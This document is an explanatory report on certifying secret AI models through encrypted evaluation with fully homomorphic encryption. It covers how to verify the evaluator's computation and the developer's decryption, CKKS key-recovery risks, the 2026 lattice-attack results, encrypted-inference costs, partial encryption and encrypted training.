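Neither a hash nor a ciphertext of the weights prevents training on the test set if the developer sees the test data before committing to the weights. Luck and colleagues examined nine recent schemes for certifying secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable to a developer that knows the audit data in advance. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is technically sound.

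### Did the evaluator run the agreed computation?

The developer receives a ciphertext that is supposed to contain the total score but can't see how the evaluator produced it. The evaluator may have skipped questions, or built the ciphertext to extract the developer's key. In the toy scheme, the evaluator could send ((16, 0), 0). If the first entry of the key is 1, this decrypts to −16, which is 48 modulo 64, and the developer announces a score of 3. If the entry is 0, the developer announces 0. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi warned in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) that a party that computes the wrong thing endangers the secrecy of the data as well as the result.

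How much the evaluator can learn about the key depends on what the developer decrypts. A total between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, so one announced score reveals at most ten entries of a key made up of zeros and ones. For a key of 938 entries, the evaluator would need at least 94 decryptions. A developer that decrypts one whole number per test, and refuses anything outside the possible range, gives away very little of the key, though these limits don't ensure that the score is correct.

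The most direct check is to repeat the computation. Operations on ciphertexts use whole numbers and involve no randomness, so two computers that run the same program on the same files should produce identical results. If the evaluator adds random noise, for example to hide traces of the questions, it has to record the seed. Repeating the computation doubles the amount of computation, and whoever does it must have the questions. The developer can do it if the evaluator publishes the questions after the test. If they have to stay secret, a second evaluator could do it.

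Checking a random sample takes much less computation. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 questions separately and publishes a hash of each encrypted result, but 50 of the results are fake. An auditor who repeats 60 questions chosen at random has about a 96% chance of hitting at least one fake. The auditor should always repeat the final addition too, because it takes little time and a single false step there can change the whole score. Sampling is less convenient when the evaluator packs hundreds of questions into each ciphertext, because the auditor then has to repeat a whole batch.

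Verifiable FHE replaces the repetition with a proof. The evaluator proves that its output ciphertext follows from the published inputs by the agreed program, and anyone can check the proof quickly. In *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice* (2024), Thibault and Walter produced the first proof of a complete TFHE bootstrap. Generating the proof took just under 20 minutes on a large server, roughly 100,000 times as long as a bootstrap of this kind without a proof, which takes on the order of 10 milliseconds. The proof was about 200 kilobytes and took less than 10 milliseconds to check. At that speed, proving 1,000 bootstraps one after another would take about two weeks, and even a small language model would need far more bootstraps than that.

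Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. Proof systems handle additions and multiplications well, but FHE also divides and rounds its ciphertexts, and the proof has to break each rounding into many small steps. *HELIOPOLIS* (2023), by Aranha, Costache and colleagues, avoids this by proving statements about the numbers inside the ciphertexts instead of the ciphertexts themselves. The party running the computation also produces the proof under encryption.

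Another method, *VERITAS* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2024), hides check values with known results in secret positions of a ciphertext. Whoever runs the computation can't tell them from the real data, so tampering is likely to spoil some of them. The data analyses tested took less than three times as long with these checks, which is much faster than proving every step. But the method was designed for schemes that calculate exactly with whole numbers, whereas CKKS is approximate. It also convinces only the key holder. In a model test, the developer would need to know the questions to work out what results its check values should give.

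For a large model, then, the realistic option is for a second party to repeat the computation, in full or by sampling. An evaluator could also run the FHE program in a secure enclave that certifies which software ran. Someone who broke into the enclave could falsify the score but would still find only encrypted weights.

### Did the developer report the right number?

A zero-knowledge proof of correct decryption prevents the developer from lying about the decrypted total. The developer proves that it knows a secret key that matches the public key and decrypts the final ciphertext to 812 plus a small amount of noise, without revealing the key or the noise. The proof covers only one ciphertext and a simple formula, so it takes far less computation than proving the whole evaluation.

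Splitting the key between developer and evaluator keeps the developer from reading the score without the evaluator, but the developer can still falsify it. To decrypt a ciphertext (*a*, *b*), each side multiplies *a* by its share of the key and publishes the product, and subtracting both products from *b* leaves the message. If the developer lowers its product by 100 times the scale, the score rises by 100. It can do this without knowing the true score, and the result looks normal. Each side therefore still has to prove that it computed its product correctly. Each also has to add noise to its product, because the product would otherwise reveal that side's share of the key.

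An evaluator that only wants to convince itself can use a cheaper trick from secure multi-party computation. It picks a secret multiplier *k* between 1 and 1,000 and two large random numbers *r* and *u*, and asks the developer to decrypt two values:

total + *r*  and  *k* × total + *u*

The evaluator subtracts *r* and *u* and checks that the second result is *k* times the first. A developer that wants to add 100 to its score has to add 100 to the first value and 100 × *k* to the second. It doesn't know *k*, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the check.

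The random numbers also hide the score from the developer during decryption, so the developer can't refuse to cooperate just because its model scored badly. But the developer now decrypts large numbers, which gives a dishonest evaluator more room to extract parts of the key. The developer should therefore agree to this only if someone has checked the evaluator's computation.

### Decrypted numbers can give away the key

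An evaluator that follows every rule may still receive enough information to find the secret key. Li and Micciancio showed this for CKKS in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) and carried out the attack on the main software libraries of the time.

The cause is the noise that CKKS leaves in its results. In the toy scheme, the sum of the two encrypted weights was ((12, 14), 62), which decrypts to 50/16 = 3.125. If the developer announces 3.125, the evaluator can multiply by 16 to recover the 50, and it knows that 62 − *a*·*s* = 50. This gives an equation without any noise:

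12*s*₁ + 14*s*₂ = 12 (mod 64)

If both key entries are 0 or 1, only the key (1, 0) fits. If the developer had rounded its answer to 3, the key (0, 1) would also have been possible. An unrounded result removes the noise that protects the key. In CKKS, a ciphertext of degree *N* provides *N* such equations for the *N* unknown entries of the key, so a single fully decrypted result can be enough to recover it.

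A developer that announces only a whole number of correct answers is mostly safe, because rounding discards the noise. It takes a greater risk if it releases more detailed results, such as the probabilities of individual answers, or the encrypted model's answers to practice questions before the test.

For those cases, the developer can add fresh random noise to the result before releasing it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved that this works in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), and calculated how much noise is needed. The new noise must be much larger than the noise already in the result. If it is a billion times as large, the computation needs about 30 extra bits of precision to keep the result equally accurate, which makes the ciphertexts larger and slower to compute on.

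The developer also has to add enough noise for the worst case. In 2024, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from an implementation that added only enough for a typical computation. In an encrypted test, the evaluator chooses the inputs, and a few extreme ones could produce far more noise than the developer expected, so the two sides should agree on a range for the inputs along with the program.

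Rounding is not a complete defence if noise can grow large enough to push a result to the wrong whole number. Other studies from 2024 showed that such errors can reveal the key even in schemes that are meant to be exact. The encryption settings should therefore make a wrong result practically impossible.

### How long do the weights stay secret?

A developer that publishes encrypted weights can't take them back. Anyone can store the file and wait for algorithms or computers that can break the encryption, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A published hash doesn't carry this risk, because a few dozen bytes can't contain a model.

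The commercial value of a model falls quickly, so a few years of secrecy may be enough to protect an investment. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after it is commercially obsolete, and personal data memorised in training may stay sensitive for decades. It is safer to give the ciphertext only to the evaluator, publish only the hash, and have the evaluator delete its copy after the test.

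Browsers deal with the same risk by combining two kinds of encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that an attacker who recorded such a connection would have to break both to read it. FHE has no easy equivalent, because the evaluator would have to run one FHE scheme inside another, multiplying an already large amount of computation. The second scheme would probably also rest on lattices, the mathematical structures behind learning with errors, since practical FHE schemes do.

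In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of the learning with errors (LWE) problem, but it turned out to contain an error. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, pointed out at the time that FHE was among the technologies built on LWE.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which had seen the work two weeks earlier, published an assessment the same day.

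Structured lattices come from polynomials like those that CKKS uses to save space and time, and the structure may also help an attacker. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time of the new algorithm is roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where *n* is the degree of the polynomials, *k* is the number of polynomial components, called the rank, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any power of *n* but much more slowly than an exponential function.

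CIRG concentrated on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US agency NIST for encryption keys and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. The new attack needs vastly more computation to break them than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* cites a Cloudflare estimate that the attack would need a quantum computer with billions of error-corrected qubits or more, while today's machines have only thousands of qubits. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

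These statements don't settle the matter for FHE, which is not one of the standards and uses very different settings:

| | ML-KEM | CKKS for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the polynomials | 256 | Often 65,536 |
| Rank | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Modulus | 3,329 | Often a number of more than 1,000 bits |
| Usual way to raise security | Higher rank | Higher degree |

In theory, the new result concerns CKKS more directly than ML-KEM. CKKS uses the same kind of ring (the system of polynomials it calculates in), and CIRG notes that the speedup appears as the degree grows, whereas ML-KEM keeps the degree fixed and raises the rank. Against earlier attacks, doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 with the same modulus roughly doubles the bits of security. In the new formula, the exponent grows with the square of log *n*, from 15² = 225 to 16² = 256, so the same doubling increases the exponent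 by only about 14%. Moving to a larger ring would therefore be a poor defence if someone made the attack practical.

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, concluded before the paper came out that the ring versions of learning with errors can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After its release, he added in an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether anyone can reduce that growth. This caveat is less reassuring for CKKS because its rank is already as low as possible.

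None of this is a practical attack on FHE. For a fixed rank, the algorithm still needs more computation as the degree of the ring rises. The formula also leaves out factors that may be enormous. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the algorithm needs extremely large degrees and that the modulus, the size of the noise and the rank strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CKKS differs from ML-KEM in all of these, so CIRG's estimate of the computation needed doesn't show whether CKKS is easier or harder to attack. Developers commonly choose CKKS settings so that the best known attacks take about 2 to the power of 128 operations, and the new algorithm would matter only if it needed fewer. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make practical systems easier to break.

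TFHE is not clearly safer. It encrypts individual numbers without the ring structure, but its bootstrapping key contains the secret key encrypted with a ring-based scheme, which an attacker could target instead.

CIRG reports that, on conventional computers, Anthropic found no better attacks against mainstream lattice systems. In a footnote, it mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices that run on conventional computers, with running times that grow slightly more slowly than exponentially. These build on a result by OpenAI, and CIRG does not estimate how much computation they would take. For weights that must stay secret for decades, they deserve as much attention as the quantum algorithm, because they don't require new hardware.

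A developer could use unstructured lattices instead of structured ones. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. But the developer would lose the packing that the ring structure allows. In the simplest unstructured scheme with the same modulus and key length, each weight would take up 65,537 numbers instead of four.

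In the same week, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to replace older encryption faster, because AI companies had privately reported other discoveries. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* cites a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI that these discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't name the affected methods. One cryptographer infers that they include 256-bit elliptic curves, but the security firm Bitsight warns against drawing such conclusions from the agency's list of algorithms. If the inference is right, the discoveries would affect the proofs around the test more than the encrypted weights, since many compact zero-knowledge proofs and most blockchain signatures use curves of about that size. A developer could then forge a proof of correct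 decryption, so new tests should use proofs based on hashes or lattices.

If an attack on the ring problems became practical, anyone who had kept a copy of the encrypted weights could decrypt them. Past scores would remain valid, because the dated hash doesn't depend on lattices and would still show which file the evaluator had tested.

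## What does an encrypted evaluation cost?

A single modern graphics processor (GPU) can run a small language model on an encrypted text of 128 tokens in under 30 seconds, and a model with eight billion weights in about 90 seconds. These systems encrypt the text but leave the weights readable. Encrypting the weights slows the computation further and turns a 14-gigabyte model into a file of several terabytes.

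### Inference times from 2016 to 2026

Microsoft Research built CryptoNets in 2016 to recognise encrypted images of handwritten digits. It was right about 99% of the time. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 250 seconds. Deeper networks were slower. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights and classifies small photographs, Njungle and Kinsy cite 2,271 seconds per photograph for a system from 2022 and 255 seconds for a later one.

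Researchers have since moved on to GPUs and language models. *THOR* (2025) took ten minutes to process a text with BERT-base, a Google model with 110 million weights that is often used to classify sentences. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same encrypted program on the same type of GPU in under 25 seconds. It kept THOR's polynomials and encryption settings but saved time with software that generates faster GPU code and schedules the work better. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta's Llama-2-7B, including the step that generates new tokens.

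All the systems in this table encrypt the inputs but not the weights. The inputs are 128 tokens long unless the table gives another length.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time per input | Loss compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *THOR* | BERT-base | One A100 | 602 s | 0.8% accuracy |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | One A100 | 24.6 s | Same polynomials as THOR |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | Eight H100s | 4.9 s | Same polynomials as THOR |
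| *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* | A model for DNA, one example | One A100-class GPU | 1.86 hours | Same prediction |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s | Perplexity 0.9% higher |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | 0.035% error in the final activations |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 22 s | Same program |
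| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, of which 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, plus 33 s per token written | None in a simulation of the errors |

Without encryption, a GPU processes such a text with BERT-base in milliseconds, so FHE still makes it thousands of times slower. But the times are falling quickly. On one H100, Fan and colleagues needed 1,652 seconds for Llama-3-8B with THOR's arrangement of the numbers and 366 seconds with their own. Using a method from Park and colleagues, You and colleagues needed 94.5 seconds on the same type of GPU. Park and colleagues estimated the times for their own system by measuring one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32.

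Using more GPUs on one text brings diminishing returns. With Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs finish a text only about four times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. An evaluator with many questions would finish sooner by running a separate question on each GPU. Eight RTX PRO 6000s would then complete a question every 11 seconds on average, instead of every 22.

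Engineers have also designed special chips for FHE, such as CraterLake. Cerium, the software described in *A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (2025), matches CraterLake's speed using ordinary GPUs. It carries out a CKKS bootstrap in 7.5 milliseconds and processes an input with Llama-3-8B in 43 seconds on several GPUs. GPU times are the safer basis for planning a test because Cerium's figures are measurements, while CraterLake's come from simulations.

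Published times are difficult to compare because, according to Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), researchers tend to report a single measure, such as the delay for one batch size, on one narrow setup. A group of FHE researchers is trying to fix this with a common benchmark, described in FHE Benchmarking's *A New Benchmarking Suite for FHE*. Entrants report time, memory, storage, data traffic and loss of accuracy, and must justify a security level of at least 128 bits. The rules for neural networks, in FHE Benchmarking's *ML Inference Workload*, use up to 10,000 handwritten digits and require 90% accuracy on a batch. That threshold is low, since Njungle and Kinsy reached 99.4% on digits under encryption, at 128 seconds per image.

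### How much slower are encrypted weights?

Few researchers have measured this. *FHEON* (2025), a toolkit for building networks that run under FHE, mentions encrypted weights only as a possible extension.

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) found that multiplying two ciphertexts takes 2.7 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers. The relinearization that follows takes 16 times as long as that simpler multiplication, so each product takes almost 19 times as long in total. The evaluator can bring this factor closer to 2.7 by adding up many products and relinearizing only the sum.

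Encrypting a language model's weights slows only the products with weight matrices. In a breakdown that Zhang and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B with readable weights, two of the large matrix products in the feed-forward block take 12.2 of 26.9 seconds, or 45%. If all the products with weight matrices together take half the time, making them 2.7 times slower makes the whole computation take about 1.9 times as long. Making them 19 times slower makes it take 10 times as long, which agrees with the tenfold slowdown mentioned earlier. The calculations below assume a factor of 5, although nobody has measured it for a large language model.

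The true factor could be higher, because several recent improvements depend on unencrypted weights. In *Terrazzo*, Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) keep every weight in the GPU's memory at its normal size, which is impossible once the weights are ciphertexts. Park and colleagues process 3,968 of their 4,096 tokens without encryption because they assume that only the end of the text is private. This saves nothing when the weights are encrypted, since even a public token then has an encrypted embedding.

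Ren and colleagues measured the arrangement that a test would use, with encrypted weights and readable images, but on the tiny digit network LeNet-5. A batch of 5,000 images took 5,647 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per image. The encrypted weights of a single layer filled 151 gigabytes, which is more than 3 megabytes for each of its fewer than 50,000 weights. This is probably because each weight has its own ciphertext, filled with copies of that weight so that it can multiply thousands of images at once.

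### How large is the encrypted model?

A developer who packs different weights into the slots of each ciphertext needs far less space. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with *N* coefficients each, and every coefficient is a number as long as the modulus. With *N* = 65,536 and a modulus of 1,500 bits, its size is

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 bits ≈ 196.6 million bits ≈ 24.6 megabytes.

It holds 32,768 weights, so each weight takes up 750 bytes, compared with 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format.

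| Model | Readable | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million weights | 0.22 GB | 82 GB |
| 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 5.2 TB |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 750 TB |

These settings are realistic. A larger modulus leaves room for more multiplications but weakens the encryption unless *N* grows too. *HE-MAN* lists the largest modulus that gives 128-bit security as 438 bits for *N* = 16,384 and 881 bits for *N* = 32,768. The limit roughly doubles when *N* doubles, which suggests about 1,760 bits for *N* = 65,536. You and colleagues use up to 1,747. In their settings, 12 of the 59 prime numbers that make up the modulus are needed for the evaluation key. If all the primes are about the same size, almost 1,400 bits remain for the ciphertexts, which gives about 700 bytes per weight instead of 750.

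The developer can shrink the file by sending a short seed in place of one of the two polynomials in each new ciphertext. That polynomial is random, so the evaluator can regenerate it from the seed. This halves the delivery to 2.6 terabytes for 7 billion weights. The developer can also encrypt weights with a smaller modulus if the evaluator will use them when few levels remain. Park and colleagues already run their largest matrix products at low levels to save time, though with unencrypted weights. With a 200-bit modulus, each weight would take 100 bytes and the whole model 0.7 terabytes.

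Sending 5.2 terabytes takes about 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Loading the weights onto a GPU is a bigger problem, because they don't fit into its memory. An RTX PRO 6000 can receive at most 63 gigabytes per second from the rest of the computer. At that speed, loading all the weights once would take 83 seconds, about as long as the whole computation for Llama-3-8B with readable weights. The evaluator would have to load them again for every question, unless it processed several questions together.

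### How long does a whole test take?

SST-2, a common test for models like BERT, measures how well a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. At 24.6 seconds per sentence, one A100 would need about 12 hours to run the 1,821 sentences in its test set. If encrypting the weights makes the model five times slower, each sentence takes about two minutes and the whole test about 61 hours. With THOR's original software and the same slowdown, the test would have taken about nine weeks.

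At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the test's 61 hours on one GPU would cost about $120, probably less than the evaluator would pay people to write the questions.

Testing Llama-3-8B on 1,000 short multiple-choice questions is also feasible. At 85 seconds per question before the same fivefold slowdown, the test takes about five days on one GPU, or 15 hours if the evaluator divides the questions among eight. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the time to load 6 terabytes of weights. Even if loading tripled the time, renting the GPUs would cost less than $1,000.

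The same budget would be enough to test how well a model predicts a given text. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in a single pass, so one text of 128 tokens provides 127 predictions to score. This test is a weaker measure of usefulness than a set of well-chosen questions, but it yields far more information per pass.

### Which tests are out of reach?

Long answers are the most obvious problem. Park and colleagues need 33 seconds on eight GPUs for each token their model writes, so an answer of 500 tokens, roughly a page, takes 4.6 hours. Generating 1,000 such answers would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $73,000 at $2 an hour. If encrypting the weights multiplies the computation by 5, the cost rises to about $370,000. A government might pay that for an important test, and it could run the questions in parallel on many machines.

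More machines don't help much with a single long answer, because each token depends on the previous one. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 33 seconds per token, 10,000 tokens take almost four days, or 19 days with the fivefold slowdown. Memory also becomes a problem, because Llama-3-8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token and reuses them to compute later tokens. These numbers fill two ciphertexts per token, so 10,000 tokens need almost 500 gigabytes with full-size ciphertexts.

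Encrypted evaluation is impractical for the largest models, even when the answers are short. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take over an hour per token on the same eight GPUs, not counting any slowdown from encrypting the weights. Dividing the model into experts doesn't reduce the time, because the evaluator has to run them all.

When a model uses tools or acts on a computer, the key holder also has to decrypt each action. If a task takes 50 commands of 200 tokens each, the model would spend almost two hours on each command, even with readable weights, and almost four days on the whole task. A website it was using would end the session long before the next command arrived. At that pace, one machine would need about eight months to complete the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

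A developer that decrypts the commands could also replace one with a better command from a stronger model, so it would have to prove 50 times per task that it had decrypted correctly.

### Fewer questions

The simplest way to save money is to test the model on fewer sentences, which makes the score less certain. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,821 sentences give a margin of error of 3.2 points at 95% confidence. A random sample of 400, drawn after the weights arrive, gives a margin of 6.8 points and cuts the time from 61 hours to 13. With 100 sentences, the margin is almost 14 points, which is small enough to expose a model that has only memorised old test sentences but too large to rank two good models.

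An evaluator willing to show the developer the questions can save time without widening the margin of error. After delivering the encrypted model, the developer runs the whole test on its own readable copy and commits to all 1,821 answers. The evaluator then runs 60 randomly chosen questions on the encrypted model and checks whether the answers match, which takes two hours at two minutes per question. If the developer has falsified 5% of its answers, the check has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The developer must prove that it decrypted the results correctly, and the two sides must agree on how many mismatches to attribute to rounding errors. A developer that falsified only 1% of its answers would go undetected more than half the time, but it would gain at most one percentage point.

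### Larger batches

Processing many inputs together saves time because some of the work is the same for all of them. On BERT-base, Shokri and Tsoutsos process 256 inputs at once on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, and need 7 seconds per input. You et al. need 17.8 seconds for one input on the same GPU. The advantage depends on the hardware. On an A100, the batch takes 30 seconds per input, longer than the 24.6 seconds You et al. need for a single input.

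With encrypted weights, an evaluator could load each part of the model once and use it for the whole batch, so the 83 seconds of loading would hardly matter. But the evaluator couldn't batch as much as Ren and colleagues did with their digit network, because giving each of 7 billion weights its own 24.6-megabyte ciphertext would make the model about 172 million gigabytes.

### Smaller models

Testing a smaller model takes even less computation, but the score applies only to that model. The protocol is therefore best suited to products that already use small models, such as fraud detectors, medical image classifiers and filters that screen requests to a chatbot.

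### Encrypting only part of the model

Many companies start from a public model and train it further on their own data. Only the changes are secret, so they need to encrypt only those. The protection against fitting the model to the test still holds as long as the published hash also covers the unencrypted weights.

*Pacifo* (2026) applies this idea to image recognition. The company retrains only the last layers of a public network. The client runs the public layers on its own unencrypted data, and encryption begins where the private layers start. In a test, the evaluator would take the client's place and run the public layers at normal speed. If a company had retrained only the last of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, it would have to encrypt about 218 million weights. Encrypted, these would fill 164 gigabytes instead of 6 terabytes, and the encrypted part of the computation would shrink to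 roughly a thirtieth.

An evaluation can take only seconds if the private part of the model is very small. *HE-OFT* (2026) cites CryptPEFT, which combines a public network with a small private adapter and classifies an image in 2.26 seconds. The adapter's owner runs it unencrypted on encrypted data, so an encrypted adapter would take somewhat longer.

Companies often retrain language models in a way that affects every layer. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) divides such a model into a public base and a private part. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the original weights would fill 512 ciphertexts, while two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, fill four. The activations become encrypted in the first layer that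 has such an addition, so the evaluator can't run the rest of the model at normal speed. But most of the products still combine encrypted activations with readable weights, which avoids most of the fivefold slowdown and nearly all of the extra storage.

Developers of secret models have tried to save time by encrypting only the most important weights. Ren and colleagues encrypted 5 of the 22 filters (small groups of weights) in the first two layers of LeNet-5. This cut the time for 5,000 images from 5,647 seconds to 190. But the network would still recognise about 81% of the digits without the encrypted filters, compared with 99% for the full network. Anyone could also try to retrain the missing filters with a few labelled images.

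Their system has another weakness when used for a test. The model's owner decrypts the outputs of the encrypted filters and returns them so that the other party can run the remaining layers without encryption. An evaluator would then see the inputs and outputs of a small part of the network. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* warns that, in a similar design, an attacker could recover each segment's weights by ordinary regression. It is safer to keep everything after the first encrypted weight encrypted until the final score, but this gives up much of the saving.

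*Encrypt What Matters* reports that encrypting only the last layer is often enough to hinder attacks by people who can see inside a model. The study aimed to limit the information that a jointly trained model leaks. A developer that wants to stop others from using its model needs more protection, because anyone who has all the other layers can train a new last layer with little compute. A company that trained its whole model in secret therefore has little choice but to encrypt nearly all of it.

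## Can a model be trained under encryption, and would that help?

A small neural network can be trained without ever decrypting the data or the weights. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, took 49 minutes on a single GPU to train one to recognise handwritten digits. Training a leading language model this way would take centuries at best, and the encryption would not stop anyone from training on a test set.

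### What encrypted training protects

*Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that has X-rays but lacks the expertise to train a model on them. The hospital encrypts the images and their labels and sends them to a cloud company. The company trains a model on the ciphertexts and returns the still-encrypted model, which only the hospital can decrypt.

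The company can't read the data, so it can't study a test question, look up the answer or write similar questions. But it can still train on questions it can't read. If someone has encrypted the test under the same key as the training data, the company can mix the two sets of ciphertexts, and the model will learn the test answers. The company could also train ten models and keep the one with the highest encrypted test score.

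The owner of the data can also cheat by putting test questions among the training examples before encrypting them. Encrypted training makes this contamination harder to find, because nobody else can search the training data for test questions.

A commitment made before the test exists already rules out training on that test, so encrypting the training adds nothing to the guarantee. Encrypted training helps when one party has confidential data and another has the computers or the skill to train a model on it.

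### Why training takes longer than testing

Consider a model with a single weight that predicts an answer by multiplying the input by that weight. The weight is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. One training step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass computes the prediction: 1 × 2 = 2.
2. Subtracting the correct answer gives the error: 2 − 6 = −4.
3. The backward pass multiplies the error by the input to find out how the weight contributed to it: −4 × 2 = −8.
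4. The update moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

The next step starts from 1.8 and arrives at 2.28, and after many steps the weight approaches 3, which gives the right answer.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 each contain a multiplication that depends on the one before, so under CKKS the new weight has three fewer levels than the old one. If the weight starts with 13 levels, the trainer would have to bootstrap it after four updates. In a test, by contrast, the evaluator can reuse the delivered weights for every question, because only the activations lose levels.

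In a deeper network, the backward pass carries the error from the last layer to the first, which makes the chain of multiplications longer. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) shortens it by giving each hidden layer its own small classifier, so that errors travel only a short distance. By the paper's formula, this removes 22 levels from the chain in a network with ten hidden layers. Bootstrapping still takes up to 86% of the time for each training step.

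Mihara bootstrapped the weights only when the next update would run out of levels, instead of after every update. In one comparison, this halved the number of bootstraps and cut training time from 4,339 to 2,774 seconds.

The backward pass also needs each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This is easy if the trainer stores the matrix by its diagonals. In the earlier example, the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gave the diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). After the swap, the rows are (1, 3) and (2, 4) and the diagonals are (1, 4) and (3, 2), so the trainer only has to rotate the second diagonal by one place. Mihara's method does this for larger matrices without multiplication, but the rotations still take time.

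Training also needs far more memory than storing the encrypted network it produces. Pirillo and Colombo's smallest encrypted network takes up 52 megabytes, but training it took 76 gigabytes of memory. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes memory as a major bottleneck in most encrypted networks.

Adding computers speeds up training less than testing, because each training step needs the weights from the previous one, while an evaluator can run 1,000 questions on 1,000 machines at once. Colombo and colleagues trained two copies of a network on half the data each and averaged their weights. This halved the time, but test accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.7%.

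### Choosing a model without seeing its score

Developers usually try several settings, such as different step sizes, and compare the results on a validation set, which is separate from both the training data and the final test. They also watch the validation score during training and stop when it no longer improves. With encrypted training, the validation scores are encrypted too, so the trainer can't tell which settings work or when to stop.

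Colombo and colleagues choose the best model under encryption. They train a model with each combination of settings, compute the encrypted validation scores and find the highest. They then use an encrypted list of ones and zeros to extract that model's weights, much as an evaluator picks out the embedding of a chosen token. The trainer passes on these weights without knowing which model scored highest.

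They tried this with four combinations of settings on measurements of 150 penguins. The validation scores ranged from 84.4% to 92.2%, and the method picked the right model. Selecting the model took about 20 seconds, but training each one took almost three and a half days, and computing each validation score another five or ten hours (the paper gives both figures). The trainer also has to finish every model, including those an ordinary developer would have abandoned after an hour.

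The key holder could also decrypt the validation scores during training and tell the trainer how to continue. This saves computation, but the key holder has to stay available, and the trainer learns something about the data from each instruction.

The simplest solution is to fix all the settings in advance, perhaps after trying them on similar public data. Mihara's unencrypted experiments on a breast cancer dataset show how this can go wrong. With one way of scaling the inputs, the weights grew out of control in all ten runs. Under encryption, nobody would have noticed until the key holder decrypted the useless result. With another, the network reached 96.4% on the test set after a fixed 100 passes through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have given 99.3%, but Mihara picked those points by their test scores, which is a mild way of fitting a model to the test, and warns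 that the higher figure is too optimistic.

### What researchers have trained so far

The first models trained under encryption used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Pirillo and Colombo cite a 2018 system that distinguished two handwritten digits with 96.4% accuracy. Their own network with one hidden layer reached 99.7%, but they measured this without encryption. They checked on one dataset that encrypted and unencrypted training gave the same accuracy, then ran their other accuracy tests unencrypted to save time.

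The table lists runs that researchers carried out under encryption. The image datasets all consist of handwritten digits.

| Work | Network | Training data | Time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues | Fewer than 100 weights | 50 images, 3 passes | 9 days | 91.9%, same as unencrypted |
| Pirillo and Colombo's software, run by Mihara | One hidden layer | 1,008 images, 1 pass | 1 hour | 75.1% |
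| Mihara, on a CPU | 6,784 weights | 4,800 images, 10 passes | 41 hours | 90.35% |
| Mihara, on a GPU | 6,784 weights | 4,800 images, 10 passes | 49 minutes | 90.35%, against 90.41% unencrypted |

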